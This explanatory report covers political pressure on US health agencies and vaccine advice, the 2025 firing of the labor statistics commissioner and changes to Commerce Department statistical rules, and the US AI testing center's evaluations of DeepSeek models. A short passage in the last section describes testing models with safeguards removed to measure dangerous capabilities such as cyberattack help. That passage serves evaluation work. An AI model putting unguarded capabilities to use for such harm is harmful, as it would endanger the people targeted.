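One explanation is political interference. Emails obtained by a House subcommittee showed that Trump's appointees had tried to change or delay the CDC's weekly scientific reports on disease. In August 2020 the CDC advised on its website that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after exposure to the virus. *The New York Times* reported that officials had posted the advice over scientists' objections, and the agency reversed it a month later. President Biden's White House also applied pressure. In August 2021 it announced a date for booster shots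 before the FDA and the CDC's advisers had reviewed the evidence, and two senior FDA vaccine officials who opposed boosters for everyone soon announced that they were leaving.

The other explanation is that health officials overstated what they knew and presented policy choices as science. Its supporters included Jay Bhattacharya, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who in 2025 took over the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and the FDA's vaccine division. They had good examples. In March 2021 the CDC's director said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and the agency had to qualify this within days. That July the CDC reported an outbreak in Massachusetts in which 74% of the 469 people infected were fully vaccinated. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, later told Congress that the rule to stay six feet apart "sort of just appeared".

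Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, conceded much of the second point in 2023. He said public health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to avoiding disruption to people's lives or children's schooling. In the Red Book's terms, closing a school is risk management. When officials said they were only following the science, the public could object to the trade-off only by rejecting the science.

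A survey of 4,208 adults in February 2022, led by Gillian SteelFisher of Harvard, supports both explanations. People with little trust in public health agencies mostly said the agencies' recommendations were politically influenced and inconsistent.

The timing does not fully fit either account. Early in 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC, according to KFF. By September, trust among Republicans had fallen to 60%. No vaccine was available yet, so overselling vaccines could not have caused that drop. It is also unclear why interference by a Republican president would have hurt trust in the CDC most among Republicans. Trump's public attacks on the agencies and anger over closures and masks are likelier causes.

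### Replacing the vaccine advisers

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025. In May, Makary and Prasad limited future approvals of Covid vaccines mainly to people over 65 or at high risk, and asked companies for new placebo trials in healthy younger people. They argued that most Americans were ignoring the advice to get regular boosters, and that distrust of that advice was spreading to essential vaccines such as the measles vaccine.

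In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC on which vaccines to recommend. He said the committee had conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only "a clean sweep" would restore public confidence. A study in *JAMA* that August found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy chose the replacements himself, which gave people who doubted his impartiality a reason to doubt the new committee's as well.

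In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office, saying she was not aligned with the president's agenda. Monarez told the Senate that Kennedy had ordered her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and to dismiss scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval and said she had told him she was not trustworthy. Several senior CDC officials resigned over her removal.

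A vaccine schedule is partly a policy choice, and countries with the same evidence can reasonably recommend different vaccines. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11 without going through the usual committee process. The administration said this would bring the United States closer to countries such as Denmark, and Kennedy predicted that it would "rebuild trust in public health" (KFF 2026). But Techdirt, a blog hostile to the change, cited a Danish official's reply that Denmark has free universal health care and less severe outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against.

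### What the CDC now says about autism

In November 2025, the CDC changed a factual finding on its autism web page. Since then, the page has said that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based because studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The health department described the edit as "gold standard" science, its term for the administration's research policy.

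No study can rule out a very small effect, but a good one can show how large the effect could plausibly be. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children, about 1% of whom received an autism diagnosis. Children given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had a 7% lower risk than those not given it, with a margin of uncertainty running from 15% lower to 2% higher. Even the top of that range would mean only about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less thoroughly, but the CDC's new page exaggerates the remaining uncertainty by giving parents no indication of how small it is. Kennedy's allies had accused earlier officials of hiding uncertainty.

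Other changes affect what the government and states count. In October 2026 the health department announced a vaccine injury program that included a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected side effects, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Payment could uncover real reactions that doctors now don't report. It would also increase the number of reports even if vaccines caused no more harm than before, so the new totals would not be comparable with the old ones.

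Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma passed laws requiring infant and child death reports to list recent vaccinations. If babies get shots at two, four and six months, the weeks immediately after those three visits make up 21 of the roughly 152 days between the ages of two and seven months. If deaths in that period were unrelated to vaccines and spread evenly, about 14% would still occur within a week of a shot. The new records will be misleading unless analysts compare them with that expected share.

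### The courts and a committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts to the childhood schedule. The administration appealed only the decision on the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

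At the hearing on October 6, the administration's lawyer said the order prevented the committee from meeting because a court might also block any new members Kennedy appointed. The appeals court's chief judge thought Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to bar the appointees. The committee had canceled two meetings by then.

The administration pursued the same goals in other ways. In June Trump signed an order telling the CDC to "realign" its childhood vaccine recommendations (CIDRAP, *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*). The health department also rewrote the committee's charter, and critics feared the changes could let Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines (CIDRAP, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*).

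The Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general, as CDC director on August 5 by 51 votes to 44, CBS News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026) reported. The agency had gone almost a year without a confirmed director. Within weeks, Kennedy reportedly asked for the Pennsylvania measles deaths to be removed from the national tally.

### Did trust fall or change sides?

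KFF has repeatedly asked Americans whether they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. The table combines KFF's reports with September 2025 figures from Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Spring 2025 | 70% | 51% | 19 points |
| September 2025 | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
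| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

Between September 2023 and January 2026, the share of adults who trust the CDC fell from 63% to 47%. Trust fell by 33 points among Democrats and rose by 3 among Republicans, which is within the margin of error. Republicans' trust had risen by 11 points by the spring of 2025, but that gain disappeared by September. Democrats' trust had dropped by 18 points by that spring and kept falling. The parties now agree more about the CDC mainly because more Democrats distrust it, as many Republicans already did.

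A later KFF poll put overall trust at 51%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Harvard's polls, which ask about health recommendations in general, show trust starting higher and falling even more steeply. Trust in the CDC's recommendations dropped from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). It had stayed between 74% and 78% in the three years before the drop (PBS, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations*). The political takeover can more easily account for a sudden drop in 2025 than the critics' explanation that officials overstated their certainty during the pandemic.

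In the same Harvard poll, 80% of Republicans approved of what federal health agencies had done since Trump returned to office, compared with 14% of Democrats. Yet well under half of Republicans trust the CDC on vaccines, while KFF found that about six in ten trust Kennedy for health information. Many apparently see Kennedy as fighting the agency, so they can approve of him without believing what it publishes.

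Kennedy's prediction about the shorter schedule did not come true. Among people who had heard about the change, 53% told KFF it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement were evenly split between the two answers, at 27% and 28%. People who dislike a policy may exaggerate its effect on their trust, but that would not explain why the policy failed to win over Kennedy's supporters.

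By O'Neill's standard, Democrats who now trust the CDC less are not making a mistake if it has become less reliable on vaccines.

### Where the rival advice comes from

Several groups began to do parts of ACIP's job in 2025:

- The Vaccine Integrity Project reviews the evidence on vaccines and presents it in public. Its host is CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, which also publishes much of the critical reporting on Kennedy's vaccine policy.
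- Medical societies turn such evidence into recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending Covid vaccines for children under two after Kennedy withdrew the federal recommendation for healthy children, and it rejected the cuts of January 2026. Societies of obstetricians and family doctors also issued their own advice.
- Alliances of states coordinate official guidance. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed one, and a group of northeastern states formed another. Democrats governed nearly all of these states.

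Kennedy accused the American Academy of Pediatrics of serving the vaccine companies that donate to it. The academy does receive those donations, and it is also suing him, so it is hardly neutral. But its advice largely continued what the CDC had recommended for years, and outsiders can read the studies behind it. The groups share experts and rely on the same research, so they are not fully independent of one another.

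### Who follows the rivals

Doctors appear to be following them. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC, and that some now write their own guidance. This matters more than the CDC's poll numbers suggest, because people in both parties trust their own doctor more than any other source of health information. A Republican family that would ignore California's health department may still accept the same advice from its pediatrician.

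In September 2025, insurers' main trade group voluntarily promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine that had been recommended as of the start of September 2025. Federal law ties insurers' duty to pay for vaccines to ACIP's recommendations, and the committee's votes also decide what the government buys through a program that serves about half of American children. A medical society can tell doctors to use a new vaccine but can't make anyone pay for it. The FDA recently approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had come to a standstill, according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026).

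CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* cites a *New York Times* count of more than 400 state vaccine bills in the year to July 2026. About half aimed to weaken vaccination rules or trust in vaccines, but only nine became law, and no state abolished its core childhood requirements. Meanwhile, a dozen states passed laws to protect childhood recommendations from federal changes.

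So far, rival sources of vaccine advice seem to have helped maintain public confidence in vaccines. In a May 2026 KFF poll, 81% of adults were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe for children, the same as in January. Confidence in the hepatitis B vaccine rose from 70% to 74%, even though Kennedy's advisers had voted to downgrade the recommendation for it. These figures cannot show what would have happened without the rival advice, and behavior may be changing more than opinion. In the same poll, 22% of parents said they had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine, compared with about one in six in the summer of 2025. However, the newer poll included only 682 parents.

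There are also signs of a partisan split. Democrats trust state officials for health information more than Republicans do, and the state alliances follow party lines. Distrust has spread beyond federal agencies too. In one year, trust in state health agencies fell from 80% to 66%, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%, according to the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health organization. Families in states outside the alliances may depend on whichever source their doctor follows.

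The rivals are also much better able to interpret evidence than to collect it. Argentina's economists could gather prices from shop websites without the government's help, but no medical society can on its own count measles cases nationwide or monitor side effects in millions of patients. States can do part of this work, as Pennsylvania did when it reported its own measles deaths.

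## US official statistics since the firing of the labor statistics commissioner in 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes the official US employment figures every month, and the Federal Reserve uses them when it sets interest rates. Private companies also estimate employment, but many adjust their estimates to match the official ones. In August 2025, President Trump accused the bureau of rigging its figures. A year later, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, dropped its own rules against political interference.

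### How the bureau counts jobs

The monthly jobs figure comes from a survey of employers. According to Manning and Mance, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, it covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites. Each reports how many people it paid in the pay period that included the 12th of the month. (The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households.)

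Staff take the employers that reported in two consecutive months, calculate the percentage change in their combined employment, and apply it to the previous month's total. They add an allowance for businesses that have just opened or closed, then remove the usual seasonal pattern.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of each month's job total about three weeks after the 12th of that month, when many employers have not yet replied to its survey. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months. Once a year it corrects the job total against state unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every job.

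| Month | First estimate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | +139,000 | +144,000 | +19,000 |
| June 2025 | +147,000 | +14,000 | −13,000 |
| July 2025 | +73,000 | +79,000 | +72,000 |

A simplified version of the first June revision shows how late replies can change an estimate so much. Suppose the employers who answered on time represent two-thirds of all jobs and added 98,000. The first estimate assumes that the rest grew at the same rate, adding another 49,000 for a total of 147,000. The late replies then show a loss of 84,000 jobs, so the second estimate is 98,000 minus 84,000, or 14,000.

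The group that replied late lost only about one job in 630. The revision removed nine-tenths of June's growth but changed the estimate of total employment, about 159 million, by less than 0.1%. The real revision was more complicated, because some replies were still missing and the bureau also recalculated the seasonal adjustment. Sampling error alone is roughly 130,000 in either direction, so even the July figure of 73,000 was consistent with a small fall in employment.

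### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its July jobs figure and cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She was an economist who had worked at the Census Bureau and the Treasury, and the Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8, Fortune (2025) reported.

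Trump called that day's numbers rigged and accused McEntarfer of faking earlier ones to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. As evidence, he said the bureau had overstated job growth by 818,000 and later by another 112,000.

Both numbers were the bureau's own corrections, published before the election. It announced the first in August 2024 and the second on November 1, four days before the vote. The November release also reported that the economy had added only 12,000 jobs in October, which was bad news for Harris. Anyone rigging the figures in her favor would have withheld them until after the election.

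McEntarfer also had little opportunity to change the monthly figures. Career economists calculate them without input from the commissioner, the bureau's only political appointee, according to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*.

A commissioner has more influence over longer-term decisions, such as which surveys to cut, when to change a method and how to explain the results, so Trump's choice of successor mattered. He first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had often criticized the bureau, published little academic research and suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of differing politics objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination.

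Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on loan to the White House. At his hearing in June 2026, Matsumoto said he did not believe anyone had fabricated the bureau's data, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He was contradicting the president who nominated him, which is some evidence of independence, though endorsing Trump's accusation might have lost him votes in the Senate. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in August. The Senate voted on dozens of other nominees at the same time, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

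The bureau's publications are better evidence, because they include two figures the administration can't have welcomed. In September 2025, a month after the firing, the bureau revised June's small job gain to a loss. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, it reported under Matsumoto that employment had barely changed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm employment little changed in September 2026*, 2026).

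### What the firing cost

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate the economic cost of the damage to trust. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures the share of newspaper articles containing terms related to the subject. Its average rose from 251 in the week before the firing to 378 in the week that began with it.

Other news that day could explain part of the rise. The researchers used 482 earlier jobs reports to estimate how much uncertainty usually follows a large revision, and accounting for this reduced the rise to 118 points. Federal Reserve governor Adriana Kugler also announced her resignation on August 1. To account for this and other events, the researchers searched Google News for articles from that week that mentioned uncertainty. Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau,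 so they attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

They then converted points into money in four steps:

1. Earlier research had associated a 90-point rise lasting a month with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. A 22-point rise would therefore mean a fall of 0.27%.
2. The new rise lasted a week, so they multiplied by 12/52, which gives 0.06%.
3. They applied that percentage to annual GDP of $31.1 trillion and got a loss of $19.3 billion.
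4. The bureau's annual budget was $704 million, so the loss was about 27 times the budget. They rounded this to about $25 for every dollar.

| Share of the rise blamed on the firing | Index points | Lost output | Loss per budget dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, after adjusting for revisions | 118 | $104 billion | $148 |
| Articles naming McEntarfer, out of those naming her or Kugler | 83 | $73 billion | $104 |
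| Uncertainty articles that mention McEntarfer or the bureau | 22 | $19 billion | $27 |

Tariffs are the most obvious problem. On July 31, the evening before the firing, Trump signed an order setting new tariff rates for dozens of countries, and most of them took effect on August 7. The researchers had chosen short windows partly to avoid the trade news of early and mid-July, but their second week coincided almost exactly with the news of these new rates.

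The search for articles removes much of the tariff effect but not all of it. For example, an article about tariffs that quoted the weak jobs figures would count towards the firing if it mentioned uncertainty and the bureau, even if it never mentioned McEntarfer. The method could also underestimate the firing's effect. The 18.6% is a share of all the week's articles about uncertainty, but the researchers applied it only to the increase in the index. Applying it to the whole index gives 70 points instead of 22, although some of those articles would have appeared after any jobs report.

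The conversion to money is even less reliable. Industrial production swings more than GDP, and if GDP fell only half as much, the ratio would drop to about $14. A week of articles expressing worry may also do less harm than the longer periods of uncertainty studied in the earlier research. But Bloom and colleagues argue that doubts about the data may outlast the headlines, and an effect that lasted a month would cost $84 billion.

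The firing probably did some economic harm, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower than $25. The estimate compares the cost of one shock to trust with the bureau's budget for a year, so it does not show that giving the bureau another dollar would produce $25 of benefits.

### The ban on adding noise

The Commerce Department's changes in 2026 affected two other agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. The first change concerned privacy. By law, neither agency may reveal what a particular person or business told it, but publishing exact figures can do so by accident. If a county has only one dental practice, an exact count of the county's dental workers reveals how many people that practice employs.

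Suppose the practice employs nine people. Statisticians can protect that figure in three ways. With *noise infusion*, they change the number slightly at random, perhaps to eight or eleven. With *suppression*, they leave the cell blank. With *coarsening*, they publish less detail, such as "fewer than 20" or a combined figure for dentists and doctors.

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated June 4, banned noise infusion in everything the two agencies publish. It made coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort. The department argued that the public should get accurate figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* adds that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. These concerns have some basis, since noise in the 2020 census produced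 neighborhoods that appeared to contain children but no adults.

Critics cited in Brookings' *What's the noise?* reply that without noise, the bureau often can't publish a figure at all, especially for small towns and minority groups. Computers have also become better at reconstructing individual records from published tables. NPR reported that the ban has already delayed new estimates from the American Community Survey, the bureau's main annual survey of households. Most economic indicators already relied on suppression, so the order does not affect them.

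The ban applies to every result, whomever it helps, and the department published it before anyone knew the figures it would affect, so it does not look much like rigging. But deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy is partly a technical judgment, and the department made it for agencies that are supposed to control their own methods. If the replacement methods protect privacy less well, fewer people may answer the 2030 census.

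### A report on noncitizen voting

On August 18, 2026, the Census Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, which matched a commercial list of voters to government citizenship records. It counted over 128 million voters as citizens and over 24,000 as noncitizens "with high confidence". Trump presented it as proof of illegal voting.

The Census Bureau report that President Trump has promoted names no authors. In NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), a bureau employee said that career staff had not done the analysis and that the team that did included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded. The employee is unnamed and is the only source for this account, but neither the bureau nor the institute responded to questions about it.

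The report gives no error rate, which matters because the cases it counts are so rare. The 24,000 cases are 0.019% of the voters analyzed. If the matching wrongly labeled just two in every 10,000 citizens as noncitizens, it would produce about 25,600 false cases, more than the report found. Such mistakes are easy to make because two people can share a name and birth date, and an immigrant who became a citizen before the election may still have an old record that lists them as foreign.

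The report's numbers also conflict. It describes more than 32 million voter records as still awaiting analysis, but its voter list contained only 146.7 million of the nearly 160 million people who voted. At most 19 million records on the list could therefore remain, and the other 13 million or so are not on it.

Even if every case of noncitizen voting in the report were real, the election result would not change. *Why the BLS Guardrails Held — and the Census Bureau's Failed* (Wolfers, 2026) compares the report's counts with Joe Biden's winning margins. The report lists 1,100 noncitizen voters in Arizona, where Biden won by about 10,000 votes, and 400 in Georgia, where he won by about 12,000.

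Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded that the Census Bureau withdraw the report. Criticism also came from outside the party. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes.

### The new integrity policy

The next day, the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy without announcing it. The policy covers the whole department, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and NIST, which houses the US AI testing center. Wolfers found the old text in an internet archive and, in his newsletter Platypus Economics, compared it with the new one.

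| | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Officials may not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes | No such rule |
| Uses of "inappropriate influence" | 10 | 0 |
| Uses of "political interference" | 4 | 0 |
| Integrity officer | Full-time career official with scientific credentials | Any "senior Department Employee", reporting to the deputy secretary |
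| Disagreement | Scientists can formally record a differing opinion | No such procedure |
| Reporting | Public annual report on complaints and outcomes | Confidential reports to the integrity officer twice a year |

The new policy does address misconduct by researchers in more detail. It defines fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, sets time limits for investigations, and allows penalties up to dismissal. Wolfers credits it for this, but argues that it covers scientists who falsify data and not the politicians who order them to.

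The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) also applies to political appointees who handle scientific information. Its definition of falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate, so an appointee who entered a false GDP figure would break the rules. Complaints about people working directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general, not the integrity officer.

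But the new text does not clearly prohibit delaying a release, choosing a convenient method or having friendly outsiders write a report. Officials seldom invented figures outright in the scandals that Aragão and Linsi studied.

The department did not answer NPR's questions about the change. Its public justification is a May 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which told agencies to rewrite their integrity policies. According to NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency, the order lists nine qualities of good science, including transparency, unbiased peer review, freedom from conflicts of interest, and openness about error and uncertainty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the order would help rebuild public trust, ExecutiveGov reported.

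The Department of Commerce sent the White House its *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) a year before the voting report appeared. Officials were therefore working towards a new policy long before the report, although Robert Santos, a former Census Bureau director, thought they might have changed the policy to accommodate it. Until agencies issued new policies, the order returned them to those in force on January 19, 2021, as the Department of the Interior noted when it restored its 2014 rules. The strong protections of January 2025 therefore probably lapsed within months.

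Neither point explains why the department left out the ban on political interference, and none of the nine qualities requires that omission. The voting report also fails the order's standard because it has no error estimates and nobody can tell whether its authors had conflicts of interest.

### Weaker rules, but mostly the same numbers

Wolfers, one of the harshest critics of these changes, still trusts the statistics. In *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn't* (2026), he wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the statistical agencies' published numbers were fake, except in the voting report. He expects career staff to keep doing honest work.

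This seems right, and it fits the unwelcome jobs figures. Some legal protection also remains. A regulation based on a 2018 law requires statistical agencies to be impartial and gives them control over their methods and release dates. It binds the Census Bureau even if the department's own policy omits these protections, so Wolfers went too far when he wrote that suppressing findings is now "fine". But the regulation depends on someone enforcing it, and it did not stop the voting report.

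Wolfers suggests that the labor bureau held up better because a Republican senator resisted Antoni's nomination and because its monthly releases get much more attention. If attention protects statistics, those that get the least are most at risk.

### Falling response rates and missing months

Falling response rates, an ordinary problem for the agencies, also make accusations of rigging easier to believe. Fewer employers answer the jobs survey than before 2020. The response rate for the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate fell from over 80% before the pandemic to under 70% in 2025. If a survey loses a quarter of its replies, its margin of error grows by about 15%, even if the people who stop answering are similar to those who still do.

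The Bureau of Labor Statistics is also short of money, and in 2025 it stopped collecting prices in several cities, including Buffalo. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, said cuts had "knee-capped" the bureau. She thought whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, but that underfunding the bureau and attacking it in speeches might do more lasting damage.

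Budget cuts under Trump did not cause all of the bureau's mistakes. In May 2024 it accidentally posted some inflation data half an hour early. That August it published the 818,000-job revision late, after giving the number to several callers. These mistakes were good reasons to question the bureau's competence, but they were not evidence that it had rigged the data.

During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, nobody collected October's consumer prices or interviewed households about work that month, so the United States has no official inflation or unemployment rate for October. The gap had a public and innocent explanation, unlike Venezuela's missing inflation figures, but people who already distrust the Bureau of Labor Statistics may not see much difference.

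There is little good evidence on how the firing affected public trust. The uncertainty index measures newspaper coverage rather than readers' beliefs. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that investors and businesses kept using the bureau's data, so the figures kept much of their credibility with the people who rely on them most.

### What outsiders could check

Some official figures would be much harder to falsify than others.

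| Figure | What outsiders could compare it with | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Prices on retailers' websites | Days |
| Unemployment rate | Anonymous survey replies, which the government publishes, and state counts of benefit claims | Weeks |
| Jobs | Private payroll data and state tax records | Days for payroll data, about half a year for tax records |
| GDP | Tax receipts, company accounts and trading partners' data | Months |
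| Population of a small town | School enrollment and other local records | Often a year or more |
| Noncitizen voters | Nothing that covers the same matched records | Not possible at present |

Even a good check may not reveal what caused a discrepancy. In September 2025 the labor bureau compared its figures with the tax records and estimated that it had overstated employment in March by 911,000. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the data, but an official who secretly added 75,000 jobs every month would create a similar gap of 900,000 in a year. Outsiders could see from the tax records that the jobs figures were wrong, but they would probably need a whistleblower to learn why. In Argentina, employees of the statistics office were the whistleblowers.

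The voting count is the hardest to check because the law forbids the Census Bureau from giving states the names of the people it matched. The bureau could still let outside researchers check a sample of the 24,000 cases and publish the share who turned out to be citizens. They could work in one of its secure data centers, where approved researchers already use confidential records.

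## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can check very little of what the US AI testing center finds, because it often tests AI models that nobody else can use yet. The center, a small unit of NIST, looks for *dangerous capabilities*, meaning a model's ability to give serious help with grave harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations, and by November its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

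### What the center does

No law requires AI companies to let the center test their models, so the center relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that companies give the center access to models before release, often with safeguards weakened or removed. A public chatbot normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it would mostly measure how well it refuses. Testing the unguarded version shows what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

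The center also tests models already on the market and writes guidance, for example on analyzing test results statistically.

The center evidently kept most of its evaluation results private even before the halt in publication. NIST said in its May announcement that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) instead gave more than 40 as the number published. NIST's list of the center's public output, which may be incomplete, includes only four that clearly evaluate particular models: two joint tests with Britain's AI institute under President Biden, and two reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic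 never provided for public transparency about testing.

### How the center graded DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, shows the center's methods in detail. V4 Pro is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download and run it. The center ran it with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It then compared V4 Pro with American models on nine *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tasks.

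| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
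| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

To combine the scores, the center used *item response theory*, a method that exam designers developed to compare students. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

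A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and V4 Pro got 800, each plus or minus about 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The center concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old.

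The choice of benchmarks explains much of this disagreement. On six of the nine, V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on four of those six it beat Opus 4.6. Most of the lag comes from the other three, which test hacking, program rewriting and puzzles. The center gives equal weight to five subject areas, and hacking and puzzles each make up a whole area. Weighting the nine results this way gives those three benchmarks half the total weight. The center also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

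But there are good reasons to give those three benchmarks a lot of weight. The puzzles and PortBench are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on the answers. The mathematics contests no longer separate the best models, which all score above 90%.

### Can a promoter of American AI grade a Chinese rival?

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". NIST also calls it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. An office with those duties has a reason to welcome a finding that a Chinese model trails American ones.

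The center's first report on DeepSeek is easier to criticize than its second. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, said DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of censorship. Security flaws and censorship matter to anyone building on a model. But low adoption describes market share, and listing it as a shortcoming makes the report look partly like advertising for American products.

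Republican Senator Ted Budd defended the reports in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for helping developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A critic could quote the letter as evidence that the center's supporters value it for helping one side.

The methods of the May 2026 report are a better defense. According to NIST, the center committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, much as the Red Book advised for chemicals. NIST cited no dated public record of that commitment, so readers have to trust NIST on this point. They can, however, download V4 Pro and rerun the public benchmarks.

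The center also published a finding unfavorable to the US. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, the center had said that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost.

The V4 Pro results are therefore fairly credible. The center's promotional role is more visible in what it chose to publish. Neither of the two evaluations on NIST's list from after the center's 2025 renaming is mainly about an American model, although most of the companies that give the center early access are American.

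### Two renamings and three directors

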